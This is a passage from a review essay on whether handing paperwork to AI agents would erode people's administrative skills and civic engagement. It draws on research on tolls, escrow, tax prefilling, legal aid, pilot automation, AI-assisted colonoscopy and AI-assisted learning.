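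It also matters whether researchers measure ability or confidence. Bisgaard (2023) developed a scale for how competent people feel at understanding rules and communicating with officials. Someone who used a good AI agent for a year might score higher on it while understanding no more than before. Officials could also mistake the agent's skill for the claimant's. *Cream‐skimming at the frontline* (2022) argues that caseworkers use clients' administrative literacy to guess who is likely to succeed, and favour those clients. A claimant whose agent writes well could benefit from this until officials stop trusting well-written letters.

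Practice probably builds administrative literacy more directly than civic skills, since a second application to the same office should be easier than the first. But these studies compare different people rather than following the same people over time, so they can't show how much anyone learns by filling out a form or forgets by delegating it.

### Help that hides the state

A citizen can't contest a programme that she doesn't know she is using. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler showed in *The Submerged State* (2011) that many Americans don't recognise the government benefits they receive. In a 2008 survey, Americans said whether they had ever used a government social programme, and then which programmes on a list they had used. Of those who had claimed the mortgage interest tax deduction, 60% had said that they had never used a government social programme, compared with 44% of people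 receiving Social Security pensions and about 25% of those on food stamps. Mettler blames the design of the programmes, since a benefit that arrives through the tax system or a private lender doesn't look like it comes from the government.

Food stamps involve a lot of paperwork, which makes the state's role hard to overlook. An AI agent that claims every benefit in the background could make food stamps as easy to overlook as a tax deduction. Recipients might then have no opinion about the rules until their benefits stopped.

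But people can also notice a programme that is easy to use. Bruch and colleagues cite Mettler's earlier research on the G.I. Bill, which paid for American veterans' education after the Second World War. Poor and working-class veterans found it fair and easy to use, and they knew exactly who was paying. It made them more engaged as citizens. An agent could have the same effect if it did the tedious work but told its user which public body made each decision.

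### Whether bad encounters cause people to withdraw

People who report bad experiences with an agency also tend to trust government less, but either could cause the other. *Not Just the Rules* finds that people report less burden when the outcome is in their favour. Claimants who lose may therefore remember the same form as less reasonable than those who win.

One way around this is to measure the rules instead of people's feelings about them. *Administrative Burden's Mass Political Effects* (2025) scores each American state on 31 features of how it ran Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, including whether they could renew or upload documents online. It compares changes in these scores with changes in turnout at national elections from 2010 to 2020. Moving from the lowest level of burden to the highest reduced a county's turnout by 1.14 percentage points. That average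 includes people who had no dealings with Medicaid, so the effect on those who did could be larger. It is unclear whether they didn't vote because they felt badly treated or because they had lost their insurance and had more urgent problems. If losing insurance was the reason, an AI agent that kept people enrolled would help even if they learned nothing from it.

A randomised experiment in Denmark found much smaller effects. In *Does Administrative Burden Affect Welfare Recipients' Institutional Trust and Political Participation?* (2025), researchers asked 2,212 recipients of unemployment insurance to recall burdensome experiences, with the type of experience assigned at random. This had little effect on their trust in institutions or their general political participation. At most, recalling some experiences slightly changed their willingness to act on unemployment policy itself. Random assignment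 guards against pre-existing differences between the groups, but remembering a tiresome meeting is a much milder experience than having to attend one every month. Danish unemployment insurance may also be less demanding than welfare in a strict American state.

In Berlin's 2021 election, many polling places ran out of ballots, closed unlawfully or kept voters queueing for hours. Kroeper, in *Election Administration Failure Leaves Persistent In Person Turnout Losses*, compared the affected precincts with others across eight elections between 2016 and 2025. Self-selection is less of a worry here because people didn't choose to live in an affected precinct because they disliked voting. In-person turnout in those precincts remained about 2 percentage points lower in later regular elections, while postal voting rose by about 1 point, making up only half of the loss. This is a reason not to expect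 too much from agents that only spare people a visit to a badly run office.

Heavy procedures also directly keep some people from voting. In *Unequal Costs*, Arnzen linked validated voting records from 2008 to 2024 with an index of how hard each state makes it to vote. Complicated rules deterred less-educated people the most, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Administrative burden disproportionately discourages less-educated individuals from voting, Brown study finds* (2026).

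Based on these studies, bad encounters with the state probably reduce participation, but by a few percentage points at most across a whole population. The studies are weaker evidence about whether people contest decisions, because most of them measure turnout and none counts appeals. Voting takes little skill, and a person can vote in every election without ever challenging a government decision.

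Some people who think speaking up is useless may also be right. Digital Government Hub (2025) summarises a report based on interviews with 260 recipients of Medicaid, food stamps and a nutrition programme for mothers and young children. Agencies mostly waited for users to send feedback and gave them little idea whether it changed anything. An AI agent could send such an agency more feedback, but it couldn't make staff read it.

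### Humiliating and instructive encounters

The effect of delegation should therefore depend on what people would have learned from the encounter. A mother on TANF in a strict state, for example, may have a caseworker who keeps demanding proof that she has looked for work. If an agent answers these demands, she is spared repeated lessons in her own powerlessness, so she should become more willing to speak up, or at least no less willing. But clients often meet the caseworker in person, where an agent can't stand in for them, so she might still go through the most degrading parts of the process even if an agent handles the tedious ones.

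Delegation could do real harm in the opposite case, such as a Head Start council. A parent who sent an agent to read the papers and submit her views would save an evening, but she would miss the discussion with other parents and the experience of seeing officials change a plan because of something she said. She would also miss out if an agent handled an appeal in which an official would have taken her argument seriously.

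Most official business is neither humiliating nor instructive. The public housing result suggests that handing a routine renewal to an AI agent would hardly affect a person's political life, though she might get worse at handling renewals herself.

The effect of success is harder to predict. A claimant who wins by her own efforts has reason to think that the agency listens to people like her, but if an agent wins for her, she may conclude only that the agent is good. However, *Administrative Burden's Mass Political Effects* also argues that people form views of government from what happens to their friends and relatives, so a win by her agent could still encourage her. She would have to know how the agent won, and she wouldn't learn from a message reading "your payment has been restored" that an official had been wrong.

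## Natural experiments and trials with earlier intermediaries

People handed official business to machines, banks and professionals long before AI agents existed. Once a machine or a bank took over a payment, people noticed the charge less, and it rose. People who had a tax preparer or a lawyer handle an application or a defence often won something they would otherwise have missed. The studies give evidence about attention and results, but none tested whether anyone became worse at dealing with officials.

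### Tolls that drivers stop noticing

American toll roads used to collect cash at a booth. From the late 1980s, many installed electronic systems such as E-ZPass, which charge a driver's account as the car passes. A driver who no longer counts out the money may pay less attention to the amount. Economists call this a loss of salience, where salience is how visible a tax, charge or decision is to the person it affects. *E-ZTAX* (Finkelstein, 2009) tested whether drivers noticed tolls less and whether toll authorities took advantage of this.

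At an antiques show in Massachusetts, Finkelstein asked 214 drivers who had come by turnpike what toll they had just paid. Of those who paid electronically, 62% wouldn't name a figure until the interviewer pressed them, compared with 2% of those who paid cash. The eventual answers were wrong for 85% of the electronic payers and 31% of the cash payers. An earlier telephone survey of people who regularly crossed the Hudson into New York found a similar gap, 83% to 40%, so familiarity with the route doesn't remove it. People who choose electronic payment might already be less careful with money, but the Massachusetts gap barely changed when she allowed for age, education, local income and the value of the car.

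Oddly, the electronic payers guessed too high. Those who got it wrong overestimated by $1.33 on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. One might expect such people to resent tolls more than cash payers do. Finkelstein's model shows why they might still put up less resistance to an increase:

perceived toll = *a* + *b* × actual toll

For a driver who pays cash and knows the price, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Electronic payment lowers *b*, so a change in the actual toll affects the driver's belief less, even if *a* is large. Someone who vaguely thinks the trip costs $2.50 won't notice when the toll goes from $1.15 to $1.40.

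To find out what authorities did, Finkelstein collected toll histories for 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, covering 50 years on average. By 2005, 87 of them had switched to electronic collection, in different years. She compared how fast each facility's toll grew before and after the switch, using the other facilities to control for general changes in tolls that year.

After the switch to electronic collection, tolls grew by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with average growth of 2%. Electronic payment took about fourteen years to reach its usual share of 60%. By then, tolls were 17% to 38% higher than they would have been under cash collection, depending on the estimation method. Finkelstein rounds this range to 20 to 40%. The cash toll rose too, so drivers who still used cash also paid more because other drivers had become less attentive to tolls.

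Politicians also seem to have become less afraid of raising tolls once collection went electronic. Under cash collection, tolls grew about 75% less in state election years than in other years. Finkelstein found no such slowdown at facilities that had switched to electronic collection, but the change is statistically clear only on some measures, mainly in years when the legislature but not the governor was up for election.

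The main weakness is that authorities chose when to switch. An authority planning to raise tolls might have installed the system first to make the increase easier to accept, or congestion on a bridge might have led to both. Finkelstein found nothing unusual in traffic, revenue or tolls in the five years before a switch, and allowing for construction projects didn't change the result. Another possible explanation is that drivers were willing to pay more because they no longer had to queue, but tolls didn't rise most on the roads where the system spared drivers the most stops. The best reason to believe that salience mattered is the election-year pattern, which none of these explanations accounts for.

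Higher tolls did not necessarily leave drivers worse off. Finkelstein had too little information on how authorities spent the money to tell whether it went into better roads or bigger payrolls.

### Property taxes paid by the bank

American homeowners usually pay property tax in one or two large cheques a year. About half of those with a mortgage pay through escrow instead. The company that services the mortgage collects money for the tax every month, along with the loan repayment and usually the insurance, and then pays the bill. Cabral and Hoxby (2012), in *The Hated Property Tax*, studied how escrow affects local taxes and resistance to them.

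Researchers asked homeowners in nine Ohio counties how much property tax they had paid in the past year and compared the answers with official records. The errors had a standard deviation of $2,215 among homeowners with escrow and $781 among those without it. Neither group consistently guessed too high or too low.

Cabral and Hoxby explain how officials could charge voters more even if voters are right on average about what they pay. Local taxes often change by referendum. Officials choose the proposal on the ballot, and voters can only accept it or keep the existing rate. The less accurately voters know what they are paying, the more a proposal can differ from what most of them want and still pass, so taxes will rise if officials want more revenue. A laboratory experiment by Sausgruber and Tyran, which Cabral and Hoxby describe, found that the form of a tax can easily mislead voters. About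 90% of inexperienced participants voted for a tax that was against their own interests when it was indirect, and about 90% voted against the same tax when it was direct.

Comparing places with a lot of escrow to places with little could be misleading, because lenders might prefer escrow for borrowers they consider unreliable, and those borrowers might also want different public services. Cabral and Hoxby therefore looked for a cause of escrow unrelated to the area, and found one in how banks are organised. A bank with a large mortgage-servicing business can add escrow cheaply, so it uses it more. These businesses are national, and a bank wouldn't set one up to suit a particular county. For each county, the researchers measured the share of local banking that belonged to such banks, counting only those that did at least half their business in other states. They then used only the differences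 in escrow that this share predicted. Borrowers could hardly have chosen lenders based on escrow, because lenders' quotes don't mention it and most people learn of it when they sign.

Property tax was $3 higher per $1,000 of home value where the share of mortgage holders with escrow was 10 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average rate of $11.50. On a $200,000 house, it adds $600 a year to a bill of $2,300. (The paper's abstract has "decrease" where the estimates show an increase.) Data from 1980 and 1990 give similar figures.

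Voters also resisted property tax less where escrow was more common. States can limit the tax in several ways, such as capping the rate or the yearly rise in a home's assessed value, and the average state had 2.76 kinds of limit. Ten percentage points more escrow meant about 0.76 fewer kinds. Voters tended to pass these limits in anger. The number of new limits rose and fell with the number of newspaper articles about property tax "revolts", and reporters routinely described the campaigners behind the best-known limits, California's Proposition 13 and Massachusetts' Proposition 2½, as tapping into voter anger.

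The direction of these results is more credible than their size. The estimated effect on tax rates is more than ten times what a plain comparison gives with the same controls. Cabral and Hoxby attribute much of the difference to poor data, because the Census Bureau had filled in 57% of the escrow answers from nearby households. Such errors do make a plain comparison understate an effect, but banks that service many mortgages may also have opened branches in places that differed in ways the census doesn't record. The estimate hardly changes when the researchers control for income, house prices and many other characteristics, so this is less likely but still possible. The result on tax limits is less reliable because it compares only whole states.

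Whether resistance helped voters is also debatable. Cabral and Hoxby found no improvement in pupils' maths or reading where escrow had raised taxes, which suggests that residents paid more without getting better schools. But in surveys from 1972 to 2005, Americans most often named property tax as the worst tax, while rating local government, which depends on it, as the best value for money. People scrutinise a charge more when they notice it, whether or not it deserves the scrutiny.

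### Tax returns that arrive filled in

An electronic toll or an escrow account leaves a person nothing to do. With a prefilled tax return, the tax authority enters the figures it already has, but the taxpayer still has to check them. This is closer to an AI agent that completes a form and waits for approval.

Checking matters because the person often knows things that the intermediary doesn't. Cabral and Hoxby point out that a homeowner would see at once that a property tax bill had his age wrong or put his house in the wrong school district, whereas a lender would have to investigate. Similarly, when an agent writes that a claimant can walk 200 metres, she knows at once whether that is true.

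People seem to check forms with their own interests in mind. In *Less Cheating?* (2021), Fochmann, Müller and Overesch had laboratory participants declare their income on forms that were blank, filled in correctly or filled in with a mistake. Participants were more honest with correct forms than with blank ones. That advantage disappeared when the form understated their income, but not when it overstated it. Taxpayers therefore can't be relied on to correct errors in their own favour as often as errors against them, though the sums in a laboratory are small and nobody there risks a real audit.

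If claimants treat an agent's drafts the same way, they will object when the agent understates their case but may let it pass when the agent exaggerates. An exaggerated claim could leave them with money to repay or facing a fraud inquiry. They will also miss losses that don't appear on the form, such as a benefit the agent did not claim.

Prefilling can also get people deductions they would otherwise miss. In 2008, Danish charities began to report donations directly to the tax authority, which then entered the deduction on donors' tax returns. Gillitzer and Skov found that the number of people receiving the deduction roughly doubled. Many donors had evidently been giving up a small sum to avoid the trouble of claiming it, or hadn't known they could claim it.

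### Help with a student aid form

People leave much larger sums unclaimed when the form is harder. Americans who want a federal grant or loan for college have to complete the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). It is long, and many of its questions are about income the family has already reported on a tax return.

In 2008, Bettinger, Long and colleagues ran a trial with the tax preparation company H&R Block, which they reported in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (2012). It involved families on low and moderate incomes who came to the company's offices in Ohio and North Carolina for help with their taxes. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups:

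- Some got help with the form. The preparer's software copied over what it could from the tax return, and the preparer asked the remaining questions, which took about ten minutes. These families also got an estimate of the aid they could expect and information about nearby colleges.
- Some got the estimate and the information, but had to complete the form themselves.
- The rest got neither.

Among families with a child about to finish high school, help with the form raised the share who applied for aid from about 40% to 56%, and the share of students who started college the next autumn from about 34% to 42%. Within three years, 36% of the students whose families got this help had completed two years of college, compared with 28% of those whose families got neither kind of help. Among adults who had never been to college, help raised applications a great deal but enrolment only slightly, perhaps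 because they also faced obstacles other than the form.

Telling families roughly how much money was available, without other help, had no detectable effect on how many applied. An AI agent that only explains a benefit may therefore achieve much less than one that completes the application.

A later experiment by Bettinger, Lee and Long, reported in *Connecting students with financial aid*, supports this. Its national sample included more than 15,000 students at less selective colleges. In early 2017 the researchers sent most of them up to four rounds of emails and two letters explaining who could get aid and how to apply. This raised applications by 3.3 percentage points. The comparison with H&R Block is loose because these students were already in college or had recently attended, and the government had just made the form easier for everyone.

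A year later, students who had received the messages were no more likely to apply than students who hadn't, even among those who had completed the form before. The messages had not created a lasting habit. An agent that helped every year wouldn't need to create one, but its users would depend on its continued help.

### Lawyers for tenants

An eviction case is more like an appeal against a refused benefit than a student aid application is, because the student aid office wasn't trying to defeat anyone's application, while a tenant facing eviction has an opponent, often one with a lawyer.

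Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy ran two randomised trials in Massachusetts to find out how much legal help such tenants need. One covered 129 cases in a District Court, according to *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court* from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The other covered 184 cases in a specialised Housing Court, according to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*. In both trials, some tenants were offered a legal aid lawyer for the whole case, while the others got limited help.

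| | District Court | Housing Court |
|---|---|---|
| How tenants came to the service | Staff contacted them early and screened them | Tenants came on their own, without screening |
| Help open to both groups | A staff lawyer helped with the written answer and requests for evidence | The same |
| One group | Offer of full representation | Offer of full representation |
| The other group | No such offer | Referral to a "lawyer for the day" scheme once the landlord sued |
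| How the lawyers worked | Confrontationally | By brokering deals |
| Result | About two-thirds kept their homes with the offer, one-third without | No significant difference |

Financial outcomes in the District Court followed the same pattern. The researchers' 2013 article in the *Harvard Law Review* reports that, in cases where rent was the main issue, tenants offered full representation gained an average of 9.4 months' rent in payments or waived debts, compared with 1.9 months' rent for tenants with limited help.

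*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) found no statistically significant evidence that the offer helped Housing Court tenants keep their homes or money. With 184 cases, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The two services also differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered. Screening may have picked out tenants whom a lawyer could help, the confrontational lawyers may have frightened landlords into offering better terms, or the lawyer for the day may have been nearly as useful as a full-time one.

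Everyone in both trials was offered some help, so the trials don't show how much the limited help was worth. They do suggest that help with drafting has limits. Tenants in the District Court could have a lawyer help write their papers, which is roughly what a good AI agent offers today. Those who got nothing more lost their homes about twice as often as those offered full representation. An agent might write an equally good answer to the landlord's claim, but it couldn't argue in court or make the landlord's lawyer worry about a trial.

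### Where an AI agent resembles these intermediaries

An AI agent could do both kinds of work for the same person. The warehouse worker is likely to gain when the agent, like the tax preparer or the tenant's lawyer, files her appeal or finds a benefit she didn't know about. But she may stop noticing what the state charges her or how it treats her if the agent pays her fees and accepts routine changes in the background, more like the electronic toll or the escrow account.

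The risk varies between official decisions. A claimant would notice if her whole benefit stopped. But if the agency recalculated it and took off a few dollars a month, or added a condition to the renewal, an agent could process the letter without her ever thinking about it. She would then drop out at the noticing stage, and most of the gain in the worked example depended on that stage.

It matters whom an AI agent's provider needs to please, as it did with the lawyers who talked consumers out of their complaints. Toll authorities and mortgage lenders had little reason to draw attention to a charge, and a government agency that supplies an AI agent might also have little reason to do so.

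An AI agent differs from tolls and escrow mainly in that it can report what it sees. An electronic toll system takes the money whether or not the toll has gone up, and an escrow bill mixes tax with insurance, loan repayments and a reserve of varying size. An agent reads every letter, keeps last year's figures and could tell the citizen that a charge has risen by a fifth, who decided on it and when the next vote is. If she reads that message, the charge could become more salient to her than it was when she paid it herself.

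There is some evidence that people react when a charge is made more visible. Cabral and Hoxby describe an experiment by Chetty, Looney and Kroft in which some grocery shelves displayed prices with sales tax included. Shoppers normally saw the tax only at the till, and they bought less of the goods with the new labels. They already owed the tax and could have worked it out themselves, although the unfamiliar labels may have confused some of them.

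Routine reports may not be enough. Finkelstein compared toll authorities that automatically sent monthly statements to drivers who paid electronically with those that sent them only on request. She found no clear difference in how much tolls rose, though her estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect. Still, many people ignore statements, and they could easily ignore an agent's monthly summary too. A report is more likely to matter if it singles out what has changed and arrives while the user can still act on it.

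Paying attention would also not protect one user if most others stopped doing so. Toll authorities set one price schedule for everybody, and they raised it as more drivers stopped paying attention to tolls. If officials learn that agents will accept a new fee or a longer form without complaint, people who still handle their own paperwork will face it too. A study that compared agent users with non-users in the same city would miss this effect, because both groups would face the same fee. Researchers would have to compare places where agents spread early with places where they spread late, as Finkelstein did with tolls.

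## Experiments and field studies on skills after automation

Unlike the studies of tolls, tax preparers and lawyers, studies in aviation, medicine and education have tested what people can still do on their own when a machine they have been using is taken away. People often do worse without it, especially at tasks that take thought. But in the largest of the trials, people who had practised writing letters with AI wrote better ones without it.

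### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots have left much of their work to machines for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. A second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

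The pilots could still steer by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off, but when the pilots flew that way on arrival, they strayed off course in just one of 48 assignments. They missed their assigned speed and altitude somewhat more often than with the autopilot, but chance could explain the difference.

Navigation was harder. A flight computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next point of the route. Without it, the pilots had to use radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six didn't fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

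The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the other altimeters, and twelve followed its reading away from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had rehearsed instrument failures in training did no better than the rest.

Every two minutes or so, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they follow what the computer is doing. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the weaker navigators may simply have been the ones who daydreamed.

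The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand, and most participants had never flown to the airport in the simulation, so some errors may have had nothing to do with automation. An older experiment makes forgetting a more plausible explanation. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills but were considerably worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the steps and recognising abnormal situations.

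Dealing with an agency depends more on keeping track of a case and diagnosing problems than on manual skills. Without her AI agent, a claimant could probably still upload documents, but she might have more trouble knowing what stage her case had reached or working out what was wrong with a letter that looked odd.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 of these doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system was installed with those done in the three months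 after, on days when it was off.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

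But the clinics changed in other ways too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from the waiting list. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients may also have been healthier, although adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the drop. Detection fell furthest at the clinics that started with the highest rates, where one would expect some decline by chance. Much of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped by 15.1 points. The 14 men's rate dropped by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance.

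The results with the AI switched on are another reason for doubt. With its help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. Either the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out that benefit, or something else about the second period made adenomas harder to find or less common.

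*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills after using AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

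| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They seem to have kept some of that gain afterwards, but that remainder almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each examination, because three of them did very few in the last phase. Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

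The timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. In an outage, someone who normally relies on an AI agent would be in the Polish doctors' position, because she would have had no time to get used to working alone.

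### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The pilots and the Polish doctors had mastered their work before they handed part of it to a machine. Casner and colleagues warn that pilots who learn less hand flying at the start may not retain it as well. Most people who give an appeal to an AI agent have never written one, so they may never learn the skill rather than forget it.

Researchers can find out whether someone has lost a skill by comparing her with her earlier self. But to find out whether an agent has kept her from acquiring one, they have to compare her with similar people who did the work unaided, because she may have improved and still know less than those people do.

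The seriousness of the problem also depends on whether people have lost a skill or never learned it. A tax adviser who has let an agent do the returns for two years can probably catch up with some practice, and will know what to revise. Someone who has never read a decision letter closely has no earlier skill to recover, and may not realise that such letters are worth checking for mistakes.

Using AI while learning doesn't always hold people back. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, and the researchers used existing records instead of assigning the training at random. Larger randomised trials give better evidence on learning, but most cover much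 shorter periods.

### When the assistant disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online trials with 1,222 Americans, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so they only needed to type "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The second trial repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

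| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to make sure that everyone could do basic fractions. But people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. In the second trial, they instead screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping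 was no longer statistically significant.

These results can't mean that AI erased a skill, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI got more practice and saw the correct solution after each mistake. The people who lost the AI may also have been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Pay didn't depend on correct answers and participants could skip problems without penalty, so a claimant whose rent depends on the outcome would presumably try harder. The researchers also tested people immediately, so any irritation at losing the assistant might have worn off by the next day.

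Some participants may also have cheated. Liu and colleagues asked them to solve the final problems without AI but could not check whether they did. When Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran pilot studies on a similar platform for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If people who had never had the sidebar cheated more often, that would have widened the gap.

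In their main study, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

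The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves. Their task resembles a first appeal more than fractions do, because they were learning an unfamiliar system in order to get something done. But they were already experienced in Python, and few claimants know as much about administrative law.

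People can also learn a good deal while help is available. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order according to five rules. During the middle 20 minutes, some people could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object. They lost part of a point for each request, and the researchers randomly assigned them a smaller or larger deduction. A third group had no AI.

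When everyone worked alone at the end, the three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took longer, about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 in the group without AI. All three groups had improved since the beginning. The group with cheap help improved least, but the evidence that it improved less than the group without AI is weak. People who had asked for help did worse later than those who hadn't, but they weren't randomly assigned to ask, and people who find puzzles difficult have more reason to.

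### Asking for answers or for hints

People use an assistant in very different ways, which averages don't show. At the end of the second fractions trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group what they had used it for. The 61% who had mostly wanted answers solved 65% of the problems they later did alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the short test at the start.

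These results don't show that hints are harmless and answers are harmful, because the people who asked for hints may have been more able or more motivated to begin with. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without AI. An assistant they didn't use can't have made them better at fractions, so they must have started out more able or more motivated, in ways that didn't show up in their answers to three easy questions.

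Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
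| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors over and over | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are tiny, and again people chose their own approach. Still, the two people with the highest scores let the assistant write the code, as the people who delegated everything did, but questioned it afterwards. By analogy, a claimant could let an agent write her whole appeal and still learn from it if she then asked why the letter relies on one criterion and not another.

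The people who kept asking the assistant to fix errors spent the most time on the task and learned the least. A claimant who spends an hour only asking an agent to make a draft stronger may therefore learn very little.

In the puzzle study, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help tended to improve more. Wu and colleagues estimate that each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. After they accounted for time spent working alone, the number of requests for help made no difference. The estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and more determined people may both think for longer and improve more. But it fits the idea that help does less harm after people have seriously tried on their own.

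A school trial provides stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided which kind of help each student got. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Bastani and colleagues gave some students ordinary access to GPT-4 during maths practice, others a guided version designed with teachers, and the rest no AI. Students with ordinary access scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* explains that these students depended on the software to solve the problems and didn't learn the underlying concepts well enough.

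Students with the guided version scored 127% higher than students without AI in practice and about the same in the exam. The guidance prevented the harm but didn't make them better at maths on their own. A claimant whose agent gives hints might likewise write much better appeals with it but be no better at writing one without it. That would still be a good result if she wants to win her case, provided the hints don't put her off finishing it.

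### Learning from a finished letter

The trials so far suggest that people learn less when AI does the work, but Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found the opposite for a task much like official correspondence. The researchers described the experiment to 150 people, and 65% of them wrongly expected participants to learn more by practising alone than with AI.

In the experiment, 2,238 Americans first tried to improve a badly written cover letter. They then had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. The researchers randomly assigned them to rewrite another letter with an AI tool that applied these principles, to rewrite it alone, or to skip the practice. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, with a cash bonus for the best tenth.

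People who had practised with the AI wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. When the researchers invited everyone back a day later for another test without AI, the difference was 0.41. With a difference of that size, the average person who had practised with the AI would outscore about two-thirds of those who had practised alone. People practising with the AI typed only about a quarter as much and reported less effort. Both weak and strong writers benefited.

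A day later, people who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised. This counts against the premise that people acquire these skills through practice. The practice lasted only a few minutes, but a citizen who writes one complaint in five years doesn't get much more.

In a further experiment with 2,003 people, some participants only saw a letter that the AI had rewritten and couldn't edit it. They improved as much as those who had practised with the tool, and the benefit again lasted until the next day. So people seem to have learned from a good example, and a few minutes of reading was enough. The abstract of *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, adds that practising with AI helped more than feedback from experienced human editors or searching online for examples and tips.

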